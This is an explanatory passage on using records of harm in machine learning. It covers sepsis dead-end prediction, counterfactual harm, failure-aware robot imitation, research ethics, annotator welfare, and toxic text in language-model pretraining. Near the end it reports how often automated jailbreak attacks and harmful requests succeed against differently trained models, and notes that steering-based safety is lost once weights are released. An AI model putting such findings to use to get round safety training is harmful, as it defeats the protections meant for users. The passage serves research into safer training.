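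They write that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, but they measured something narrower. Twenty-four hours before the end of the record, the system flagged the current treatment of 12.2% of the patients who later died and 0.6% of those who survived. The test group contained 282 patients who died, so the 12.2% represents at most 34 people. Four hours before the end, the figures were 20.1% and 0.5%.

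The flags therefore distinguish the two groups with few false alarms, though they miss most of the patients who die. But a flag is the model's prediction, and nobody measured how the flagged treatments affected the patients.

The flags are also much looser than the definition of a dead-end. The system raises its "red" flag when the estimated lowest chance of death is at least 25% and the estimated highest chance of recovery is at most 75%. To judge a patient's situation rather than a single treatment, it uses the median of the 25 treatments, so up to half of them may look better than the threshold. A flagged patient could therefore have a good chance of recovery by the model's own estimate. Fatemi and colleagues say that clinicians should not read the flags as exact dead-ends. They also chose the thresholds using results from the test patients, so the reported error rates are probably somewhat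 too low.

### Why the records do not prove cause

Sicker patients get stronger treatment, which can make a good treatment look deadly. Suppose a high dose of a drug lowers the risk of death for everyone, but doctors give it mostly to severe cases (the numbers are invented):

| | High dose: deaths | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
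| All patients | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

A learner without data on severity would conclude that the high dose more than doubles the risk of death. The networks in the sepsis study used 44 measurements of severity, including blood pressure and a score for organ failure. They could not adjust for anything a doctor noticed at the bedside that nobody entered as a measurement.

Fatemi and colleagues try to rule out this explanation by comparing 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, aligned at the moment of their first flag. The two groups had similar values and organ-failure scores before the flag and diverged afterwards. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the groups were not inherently different and that the choice of treatment may have played a part. This is suggestive, but aligning patients at the point where the model's values first cross a threshold tends to make those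 values look alike beforehand. The sharp rise in vasopressors and fluids around that time could be a cause of the decline or the doctors' response to it.

Another piece of their evidence is that even the fifth-highest-rated of the 25 treatments had a higher estimated value than the one the patient received. But picking highly rated options from a list favours those that the model overrates. In the earlier example with 25 equally good treatments, the fifth-highest estimate would be about 9 percentage points too high. The error may be worse for treatments that no similar patient received. If doctors gave a vasopressor to every patient whose blood pressure fell below some level, the archive has no comparable patients who went without it, so any estimate for withholding the drug is a guess.

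Decisions to stop treatment are a further problem. In this study, "death" means the last entry in the record of a patient who died, which may come when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks for treatment to end. Fatemi and colleagues reproduce the notes of three patients who died, all of which mention a move to comfort care, and see such notes as confirming that dead-ends exist. But if doctors withdraw treatment whenever they believe recovery is impossible, nearly all of those patients will die, and the records can't show whether any would have recovered with more treatment. A system trained on these deaths may learn to predict when doctors stop treatment. If doctors then rely on its warnings to make that decision, it could help cause the deaths it predicts.

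Fatemi and colleagues did not test the system on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice, and they acknowledge both gaps. A trial could show whether avoiding the flagged treatments saves lives, but it would raise its own questions of ethics and consent.

### Earlier warnings

Overrated treatments are a problem for Dead-end Discovery too, because the system misses a danger when its network overestimates a treatment's safety. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the method more cautious by adding a penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments that rarely appear in the records. They also trained the networks to estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment, then judged the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%.

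They trained and tested both methods on 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer version of the database, 836 of whom died. The new method raised its warnings 10 hours earlier on average. The AUROC for telling patients who died from those who survived was:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome (the original approach) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Worst outcomes | 0.77 | 0.79 |

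Either change alone produces most of the improvement. The 20% increase in detection reported in the abstract is the rise in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.79, and does not mean the system found 20% more of the dying patients. The earlier warnings are weaker evidence than the AUROC, because making any alarm more sensitive triggers it sooner, and the new method also flagged survivors earlier by a similar amount.

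With perfect estimates, looking at the worst tenth of outcomes would rank patients no better than looking at their overall risk of death. A patient either dies or does not, so if a treatment carries a 4% risk of death, deaths make up 40% of the worst tenth of outcomes. At any risk of 10% or more, they make up all of it. The new measure would therefore multiply the risk by ten, up to a maximum of 100%. The gain in AUROC presumably comes from the networks making smaller or less harmful errors when they learn a distribution. This is still useful, but another hospital's data might not show the same gain.

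The original method's AUROC of 0.66 is closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect (1.0). The low false-alarm rate in the 2021 study came with many missed deaths. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

### Deaths that the treatment did not cause

Even a perfect estimate of the risk of death would not show how much harm a treatment does. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 20% of patients die, but only Treatment 2 causes deaths.

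| | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Recover in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Half of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 2 would have died anyway, so the treatment kills the other half, or 10% of all patients. Doctors prefer treatment 1 for this reason. Dead-end Discovery would rate the two equally, because each leaves a 20% chance of death.

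Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing the actual outcome with the one that would have followed some default action, such as giving no treatment or standard care. If U measures how good an outcome is for the patient,

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)).

Because of the maximum with 0, patients who do better than under the default do not cancel out those who do worse. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two outcomes swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the ordinary gain in expected utility equals benefit minus harm. This is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2, so a system that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

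Richens and colleagues make the system avoid harm by subtracting a penalty, so that it maximises U − λ × harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The system will now accept one more unit of harm only for at least two more units of benefit.

This is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never chooses that trade, however heavy the penalty, and may cancel the investment instead. It treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. A dosing system with the same fault would count a very sick patient's likely death against whatever treatment it gave.

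Richens and colleagues also used their method to choose drug doses, with a dose-response model learned from randomised trial data. Choosing doses by their average effect led to unnecessarily harmful doses. Their counterfactual method found doses that were significantly less harmful and just as effective.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Randomised trials of the two treatments in the example would give identical results, in which 20% of treated patients die, compared with 50% of untreated ones. From those results alone, the share of patients killed by either treatment could be anything from 0% to 20%. Doctors can tell the two apart only because they know how the treatments work. A system needs that knowledge as a causal model, and its estimate of harm can be no better than the model. Hospital records are worse than a trial,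 because estimating even the average effect from them requires further assumptions.

### Failed runs should not be copied

A builder who has recorded failures must also decide where to use them in training. A recorded collision shows that a move was dangerous, but it doesn't show the right move. If the builder adds it to the demonstrations, the policy may learn to collide.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep the two kinds of run apart. Their robot has to reach a goal in a cluttered room without a map for planning its route. Its training data came from a simulator and consisted of 200,000 recorded steps, nine-tenths of them from successful runs and one-tenth from runs that ended in a collision. Training has two parts:

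1. One set of networks estimates how good each situation and move is. It learns from both kinds of run, and each collision lowers its estimates for moves like those that led to it.
2. The policy learns only from successful runs. It copies each recorded move with a weight that grows with the estimated advantage of that move over the usual one in the same situation.

Suppose two successful runs pass the same table, one with plenty of room and one with very little. Collisions in other runs will have lowered the value of passing so close, so the policy copies the wider path more strongly. It never copies a move from a run that ended in a collision. Collision data made up only 1.5% of each batch used to train the first set of networks, because a larger share might have made the robot too cautious.

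Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training in three simulated rooms:

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions inform the values only | 85.3% | 10.9% |
| Same learning algorithm, successful runs only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Behaviour cloning, successful runs only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Collisions mixed in with everything else | 80.8% | 14.8% |

This order is expected if failures help the estimates and damage the imitation, but the differences are small and the reported spreads overlap. With 50 tasks in each room and three trials, 10.9% is about 49 collisions in 450 runs, compared with about 59 for behaviour cloning, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap between separating the collisions and mixing them in is larger and more convincing. On real robots, the new method avoided collisions where the others crashed or got stuck, but Wang and colleagues present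 these tests as example runs and give no failure rates.

Work on SAFER, a robotics method that learns skills from recorded data, also found that a system committed more safety violations when it imitated unsafe data. Two separate projects support the rule, though both concern robots.

The rule is harder to apply in a hospital. When a robot hits a wall, its own moves usually caused the crash, so leaving the whole run out of the imitation data loses little. But a patient may die even after the right treatment. If the builder removes everyone who died, the policy loses many examples of good care for the sickest patients. It would be better to remove only the decisions that a clinician reviewing the case judges to be wrong.

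### A few bad runs among many unlabelled ones

Wang and colleagues knew how every run ended, but SafeMIL and OSIL need only a few runs marked as bad among many unlabelled ones. The mark applies to the whole run, so the learner must infer which steps were dangerous.

SafeMIL uses multiple-instance learning, which assumes that a bad run contains at least one bad step, to learn a cost for each combination of situation and action. The policy then avoids combinations with a high cost. OSIL also infers a cost from the bad runs and limits it while the policy pursues its task. Like the navigation study, both methods use the bad runs to identify danger rather than as behaviour to copy.

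The unlabelled runs provide a comparison. Suppose a driving archive has ten drives marked as bad and 1,000 unlabelled ones (again, the numbers are invented). All the drives include braking, so braking gets a low penalty. Running a red light occurs in all ten bad drives and in 2% of the others, so it gets a high penalty. But if it rained during four of the bad drives and 20% of the others, rain will also look suspicious. With only ten bad drives, a coincidence at least this large happens about one time in eight, and an archive contains many features that could coincide. Bad drives from a wider range of conditions would help separate causes from coincidences.

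Multiple-instance learning is a poor match for hospital deaths, because a patient can die even when no one took a bad step. A learner trained as if every death involved a bad step will classify as harmful whatever the sickest patients typically receive. The method would suit reports of specific errors better, such as a nurse recording a tenfold overdose, because a hospital stay with such a report contains at least one bad step.

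## Decide whether to collect harmful data, and protect the people involved

Records of past harm contain only cases that occurred and that somebody wrote down. When a filter keeps missing a new insult, or an archive has no comparable patients who went without a drug, the builder may want to collect the missing cases. The ways of doing this differ in how much new harm they cause and who suffers it.

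| Way of getting the data | Example | People at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Searching a forum for hateful posts | Those who read and label the posts, and those the posts attack if they spread further |
| Eliciting it | Paying people to write hateful messages | The writers, as well as the readers |
| Generating it by machine | Having a language model write the messages | Anyone who checks the output |
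| Causing the harm | Giving patients a dose to see whether it is too high | The patients |

A hateful message written for a dataset need never reach the people it insults, but nobody can record the effects of an overdose unless a patient receives one. Medicine has detailed rules about when researchers may take that kind of risk. (For CSAM, the law in most countries leaves an ordinary builder none of these options.)

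### Trials that may harm their participants

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), first adopted in 1964, sets out rules for research on people. Researchers must assess the foreseeable risks before they start, and they must never put the search for knowledge ahead of the participants' rights and interests. An independent ethics committee must approve the plan. Participants must understand the aims, methods and risks and agree freely, and they may withdraw at any time without penalty. If the risks outweigh the benefits, or the results become conclusive, the researchers must decide whether to continue, change or immediately stop the study.

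The declaration also restricts what the comparison group may receive. Researchers normally have to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. They may also do so for compelling methodological reasons, but only if going without the proven treatment adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm.

Even with consent, a doctor should not knowingly give half the patients a worse treatment. A trial therefore needs equipoise, which is uncertainty about which treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) argued that doctors had misunderstood this requirement, and that honest disagreement among experts is enough. He called this state clinical equipoise. If the evidence had to be exactly balanced, he reasoned, the first small difference in results would upset the balance, and hardly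 any trial could continue. Under clinical equipoise, a doctor who prefers the new treatment may still enrol patients if competent colleagues prefer the old one and a successful trial could be expected to settle the disagreement.

Freedman argues that a doctor's hunch has no special standing if it would not convince colleagues, even if some patients would rather rely on it than wait for the profession to agree. He reasons that doctors earn their licences by showing knowledge, not by guessing well. This seems right as a rule for doctors, though a patient deciding whether to take part might still want to hear about the hunch.

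Clinical equipoise ends when the evidence for one treatment is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew it would still choose the other. In many trials, an independent committee watches for this point by reviewing the results as they come in, while the treating doctors do not see them. But frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If two treatments are equally good and the committee tests for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. One common stopping rule brings this back to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each check. A stricter rule makes a false alarm less likely, but may keep some patients on the worse treatment for longer.

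Trials do produce harmful examples, which are the bad outcomes in whichever group does worse. Researchers may collect them only while experts disagree about which group will do worse. A builder could perhaps randomise patients between starting vasopressin early and late, since the rule that Kalimouttou and colleagues learned differed so much from what clinicians did, but nobody could ethically randomise them between an ordinary dose and a tenfold overdose. Ethical trials can therefore supply failures near the edge of accepted practice, but not far beyond it.

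### The vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau

Whether a trial harms anyone can depend on what the participants would otherwise have received. Babies can catch hepatitis B from their mothers at birth, and the infection often becomes lifelong. Guinea-Bissau vaccinates babies from six weeks. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical*, Danish researchers with a $1.6 million grant from the US government planned to enrol 14,000 newborns and vaccinate half at birth and the rest at six weeks.

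The World Health Organization (WHO) objected to the trial in its February 2026 *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*. A dose at birth prevents 70% to 95% of mother-to-child infections, so withholding it would expose babies to chronic infection, cirrhosis and liver cancer. WHO argued that a shortage of resources in the host country could not justify withholding the dose.

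The researchers replied in Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) that no child would receive less than national policy provided, and that without the trial none of the 14,000 would get the birth dose. They accepted that the vaccine protects against hepatitis B and wanted to know whether giving it alongside two other vaccines at birth had wider effects on health, good or bad. WHO saw no credible evidence of a safety problem that would justify the risk.

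Richens and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default action, and the two sides here used different defaults. If the default is national policy, the trial protects up to 7,000 babies and harms nobody unless the extra dose is itself harmful. If the default is the best proven care, the trial leaves 7,000 babies unprotected for six weeks. WHO estimates that more than 12% of adults in the country have chronic hepatitis B. If 12% of the mothers have it, about 840 of those 7,000 babies would be born to an infected mother.

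WHO has the stronger case under the declaration, which makes the best proven treatment the default. The researchers' reason for not screening the mothers also seems weak. They worried about identifying infected mothers who might not get treatment, but screening would have let them vaccinate the babies most at risk.

Africanews' *La Guinée-Bissau renonce à un essai clinique dangereux pour les nourrissons* reported in November 2026 that Guinea-Bissau had abandoned the trial. Six of the 15 members of the ethics committee at the researchers' Danish university had resigned in protest at its approval. Cancelling the trial does not by itself give any baby the birth dose, which the country plans to introduce by 2028.

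### Using data from past unethical experiments

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp immersed prisoners in ice water to study hypothermia, and dozens died. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, an American physiologist, wanted to use the results because no ethical experiment could let a person get that cold. Others have argued that refusing to use the data saves none of the victims and might lead to a patient's death today.

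One objection is that the victims never agreed, and that a scientist who benefits from their suffering becomes partly complicit in it. Another is that using the results gives researchers more reason to do such work. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher argued in 1966 that journals should therefore refuse unethically obtained results, even valuable ones. Under the declaration, journals should also not accept reports of research that breaks its principles.

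The data may also be unreliable. Robert Berger, a surgeon, examined the Dachau records in 1990 and found an erratic experiment with incomplete results and signs of falsification. He concluded that the data could not advance science or save lives. If he is right, there is little dilemma about whether to use them, but there would be one if the experiment had been well run.

Deterrence matters most when the people responsible can still profit. It is a weak reason to reject the work of doctors who died decades ago, but a strong reason not to buy a dataset from a contractor that mistreats its annotators, because the payment helps fund the next dataset. Old data seem acceptable only if they are reliable, nothing else answers the question, the people responsible gain nothing, and anyone using them discloses where they came from.

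### A framework for harmful text

With hateful text, builders less often have to ask whether they may collect any at all than how to protect the people involved. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, classify the risks by the type of harm, whether the researchers went looking for the material, and whom it affects. (NLP stands for natural language processing.)

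Hateful text can affect the people it describes, those who collect or label it, and those who read the published research. Researchers who seek it out see a lot of it but can prepare, while someone cleaning web pages for a translation system may see less but come across it without warning. A dataset can also misrepresent a group by showing it only as the target of abuse or by leaving it out. For example, deleting every message that contains the word "gay" would remove conversations about sexual health along with some insults.

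For researchers who handle such text, Kirk and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Brief everyone on the aims and likely risks, and include at least one person with experience or review earlier work thoroughly.
2. Check in regularly, and give people both anonymous and individual ways to report problems.
3. Limit exposure. Engineers can write and test their code on dummy text, and methods that need fewer labels leave annotators with less to read. Masking offensive words may help too, but can make a message impossible to judge.
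4. Provide psychological support, or at least direct people to services they can use.
5. Debrief the team at the end and record what went wrong.

When publishing, the researchers should put a content warning at least a page before the first example, make clear that the words are not theirs, and correct any false claims. They should also remove usernames and replace slurs and group names with placeholders where possible. Kirk and colleagues provide a checklist, HARMCHECK, for documenting these precautions.

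Publication can put researchers in danger. After one paper on online misogyny, people abused its authors, published their personal information and complained to their funders. Kirk and colleagues therefore advise researchers to warn their employers in advance and remove their personal contact details from the web.

These steps are sensible, but Kirk and colleagues did not test whether they reduce distress. They also acknowledge that, as well-resourced researchers at Western institutions, they cannot claim to have centred the views of annotators, who are often underpaid.

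### Paying people to write hate

Vidgen, a co-author of the framework, had already led a project that deliberately elicited hateful text. In *Learning from the Worst* (2021), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues asked annotators to write messages that a classifier would get wrong, either hateful messages it would label harmless or the reverse. Other annotators checked the labels, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the results before the next round.

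Over four rounds, the team produced about 40,000 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, annotators also made small changes to existing entries, usually to make a hateful message harmless or a harmless one hateful. These pairs are particularly informative because a classifier can learn from them which differences matter, information that a one-class detector doesn't get from safe examples.

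The classifier misjudged about 55% of the entries in the first round and about 28% in the fourth. It probably improved, and it also did better on a separate set of tests. But the error rates are not directly comparable, because the annotators' instructions changed between rounds. They also do not predict the classifier's miss rate on ordinary traffic, because people wrote many of the entries to fool it.

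The researchers used a trained team of about 20 annotators instead of an anonymous crowd, and kept in regular contact with them. This made the annotators easier to support but exposed each of them to more hateful content. Shared equally, the roughly 22,000 hateful entries come to about 1,100 per person. If two colleagues had checked each entry, every annotator would have read another 2,200.

### What the work does to people

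In a 2024 study, Spence and colleagues surveyed content moderators and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. A survey taken at one time cannot prove that the work caused the distress, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did. Much of what moderators see is images and video, so the rate could differ for people who only read text.

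A much higher figure comes from Kenya, where doctors diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The moderators were suing Meta, Facebook's owner, and its contractor Sama, and their lawyers filed the diagnoses as evidence in 2024. Diagnoses are better evidence than complaints, but people who join a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than moderators in general.

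Sama had also labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* magazine that its workers in Kenya had read descriptions of violence, hate and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter. The claims in his report rest on different kinds of evidence:

- **Pay.** *TIME* reviewed internal documents, including payslips, and put take-home pay at about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the filter.
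- **Psychological harm.** Four workers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them. This is testimony, not a diagnosis or a measured rate.
- **Workload.** Workers described having to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama gave the number as 70.
- **Support.** The workers described counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that they could see trained therapists at any time.

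Later that year, moderators petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. The petition is only a request, so it does not resolve the disagreements over workload and support.

Even material that raters judge harmless can frighten them. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence. The raters mentioned fear 233 times, more than any other emotion. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent images, but the next largest number were about images the raters had not considered harmful. Some found distorted faces scary, for example. The study did not measure lasting distress, but it suggests that a warning listing only bias, sexual content and violence would miss some of what upsets people.

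### Telling workers what they will see

Consent means little if workers don't know what they are agreeing to. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed tasks involving sensitive material for crowdsourcing platforms, where anyone can take on small paid jobs. The designers' warnings to workers ranged from detailed descriptions to a few keywords. One designer assumed that the internet had already desensitised most workers to such material. Another was surprised when a worker reported getting PTSD from a task.

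Several designers worried that a warning would bias the answers or deter workers. One regarded warnings as a last resort in some studies. But another had noticed that workers gave shorter and vaguer answers when he had not warned them properly. Some companies had guidelines, but one designer expected no consequences for ignoring them.

The designers' methods of noticing harm were also unreliable. One platform showed its feedback form only to workers who finished the task, so the feedback left out those who quit because it upset them. One designer worked around this by showing a feedback form to anyone who tried to leave early.

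In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three platform representatives. Workers generally wanted clear, specific warnings, though some cared more about pay or whether the task was fun. Some liked the idea of a filter that would hide certain kinds of task, while others feared losing work. One worker learned only after seeing a violent fight that they never wanted to do such a task again, so workers must be free to stop even after a good warning.

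One platform representative suggested telling workers how likely they were to see a given kind of material, for example 1 item in 100. Giving a frequency is a good idea, because "may contain sensitive content" could describe one bad message or hundreds. The same person proposed letting workers answer five extra harmless questions instead of a harmful one, for the same pay. In the interviews, one designer told workers that they could leave whenever they liked, but they lost their pay if they did. Swapping questions is fairer than that, but workers still have to do extra work to protect themselves.

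Both studies were small, and nearly all the participants were in the United States or Britain, so they are weak evidence about conditions at contractors in Kenya. Qian and colleagues conclude that some of this work should not go to crowd workers at all.

Letting people leave may also bias the data. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. If the people most hurt by such language avoid the task, the remaining annotators may label too much of it harmless. Consulting the targeted group about the labelling rules, and paying members who choose to review a small, difficult sample, would be a better remedy than keeping distressed people at work.

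### Synthetic hateful text

A language model can write thousands of hateful messages without a human author. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) used one to produce ToxiGen, the collection of 274,000 hateful and harmless statements described earlier. People who checked a sample labelled 94.5% of the supposedly toxic statements as hate speech.

Generating text by machine spares people from writing it, but somebody still has to check it. Reading a sample is often enough to estimate how many labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong, reading 500 of the 274,000 statements estimates that rate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. This doesn't correct the errors in the unread statements, and classifiers trained on the data may still learn from them.

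The bigger loss is realism. Casula and colleagues (2024) had language models paraphrase real messages and annotated 3,500 examples by hand. Training on the paraphrases sometimes helped classifiers deal with text from new sources. However, the paraphrases differed from real messages in language and in how many were hateful. They also mentioned specific identity groups much less often, especially in messages attacking people for more than one identity. A filter trained on such data might therefore miss abuse of the people who most need protection.

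A model is also unlikely to invent the coded insult that a group of users will adopt next month. Once moderators have found a few real examples, the model can produce variations on them. Synthetic text is therefore most useful for extending a small collection of real messages, and tests should use real messages.

### Is the filter worth the harm?

Hate can severely damage the mental health of the people it targets, so blocking a hateful message before they read it benefits them. In the invented example from the beginning, a filter caught 80 of the 100 hateful messages among 10,000. If 50 people would have read each message, the filter prevents 4,000 readings. A new dataset that helped it catch 85 would prevent another 250 for every 10,000 messages. The annotators read the dataset only once, while the improved filter can run for years.

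This benefit depends on somebody using the filter. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (Wong, 2024) reviewed 48 detection systems from 2016 to 2020 and found that most never got beyond publication of their training data. The most-cited paper in the field had 2,861 academic citations but appeared only twice in a large database of policy documents. Only two systems, both from the same project, clearly contributed to the communities they were meant to help.

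Policy documents are a poor measure of use, however, because social media companies build their own filters and need not reveal which research helped them. Wong's review therefore does not show that filters are useless. But it does mean that researchers should cite benefits to users as a reason for exposing annotators to hate only if somebody has a realistic plan to deploy the result.

Annotators should not have to accept serious harm so that many other people can each gain a little, even if the total benefit to users is large.

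### Deciding on one dataset

Suppose a messaging service finds that its filter misses a new coded insult against a religious minority. Its team proposes paying 200 anonymous crowd workers to write 20,000 hateful messages that get past the filter, then publishing all the messages. The service can assess this proposal by asking six questions in order.

1. **Does it need the data?** The service intends to deploy the improved filter, so there is a real use. But it needs far fewer messages to measure the problem. If the true miss rate is 20%, a test on 400 randomly chosen hateful messages has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Using 20,000 would reduce this to 0.3, which is unlikely to change any decision.
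2. **Are there alternatives?** Users have already reported 400 messages containing the insult, and moderators have confirmed them. These can form the test set, although they leave out abuse that nobody reported. For training, the team can search unlabelled traffic and generate variations by machine. If the filter still misses too many of the reported messages, people could write 600 more, in batches of 200.
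3. **Can people give real consent?** The service hires 12 trained annotators for this instead of using an anonymous crowd. It tells them which group the messages attack and how many they will read, and pays them for the full shift if they stop. They can choose other work at the same pay. The team also consults members of the minority about the plan and pays them for their time.
4. **How will it limit exposure?** If one person writes each message and two others check it, 600 messages involve 1,800 encounters, or 150 per annotator. At no more than 15 a day, this takes ten working days. The limit of 15 is a guess, so the team measures distress before, during and after the work, including among people who quit. It pauses if anyone has a serious reaction and reviews the limit before starting another batch.
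5. **Who can see the stored messages?** Only the people training or testing the filter have access. The team keeps the writers' names separate, uses dummy text for routine programming and sets a date for deleting the data.
6. **What should it release?** A public collection of messages that fooled the filter would help people who want to evade it. The service publishes its methods, error rates and a HARMCHECK statement, with placeholders in any examples. Outside researchers can apply to see the full text under an agreement that forbids them from sharing it.

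The service should reject the original proposal. It can approve the smaller one if the reported messages and machine-written variations are not enough and the consultation raises no serious objection. The team must also decide how to train on the messages without making another model better at producing them. If the first 200 messages do not reduce the miss rate on the reported messages, the service should find out why before asking anyone to write more.

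## Decide how harmful data enters training

The safest way for the messaging service to use its hateful messages is to train a separate classifier that outputs only a score for each message. Deciding how to use them is harder for a model that writes text, such as a chatbot, because learning to predict hateful messages also means learning to write them.

Such a model usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce chosen answers to a much smaller set of prompts. In preference training, it gets two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

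In pretraining, the model normally learns to imitate all its training text. In fine-tuning, a builder can put a harmful request in the prompt and train the model to imitate only the safe reply. In preference training, the harmful text can be the rejected answer. The last two methods let the model learn from harmful text without imitating it, much as the navigation robot learned from collisions without copying them.

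### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers commonly remove toxic text before pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, Beam's developers used automated filters to remove sexual content and unnecessary personal data from their text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic text might be useful. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained two models on each mixture.

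They expected a benefit because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions in its internal activations. If v is the direction of a concept, as an arrow of length 1, its entanglement is

E = the largest |v · w| over the directions w of all other concepts.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. In a toy model with 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, even the most evenly spread arrangement has an entanglement of about 0.43. When Li and colleagues made some concepts rare in the training data, those concepts were more entangled than the rest, and adding data reduced the difference. Suppressing toxicity may therefore damage unrelated abilities if toxicity is rare in pretraining.

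The experiment used steering to suppress toxicity in Olmo, shifting some of the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it wrote. Perspective API then scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column gives the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
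|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before steering and less toxic after it. But the same steering also damaged the 4chan model more, so it is fairer to compare models with similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other test (14.3 against 13.3).

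The result for preference training is more convincing because the losses were nearly equal. After the same preference training, the clean model scored 38.9 and 29.7 on the two tests, while the 10% model scored 27.5 and 13.0. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models differed by only about two points. The benefit did not keep growing as the percentage rose, and with steering, mixtures above 10% did worse than 10%.

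Li and colleagues did not try adding the same amount of harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit might come from having more text, or more informal text. They also report that automated attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 4chan model with strong steering, compared with 46% against the clean model, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Steering helps only while it is on. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can run the model without steering, and the 4chan version is then the more toxic of the two.

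Builders can also rewrite toxic text instead of keeping or deleting it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that training on a rewritten corpus made models substantially less toxic but their writing slightly worse. Heavy rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotion, which a hate-speech filter has to recognize.

### Rewriting, refusing and labelling

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing harmful material with several ways of putting it in a safer context. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. Each row of the table after the second adds something to the row above.

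| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing requests based on text with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts about why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues measured these rates after standard safety training followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Before that fine-tuning, almost no harmful requests succeeded on any of the main models they compared, so an ordinary safety test would not have shown the difference.

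The paper concludes that filtering alone makes a model less safe because the model never learns how to respond to harmful material. That is plausible, but keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of factual and varied writing, and that loss could explain a rise of five percentage points. The paper also says that the moral education texts brought the largest gain, but by its own figures they brought the smallest of the three, at 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals.

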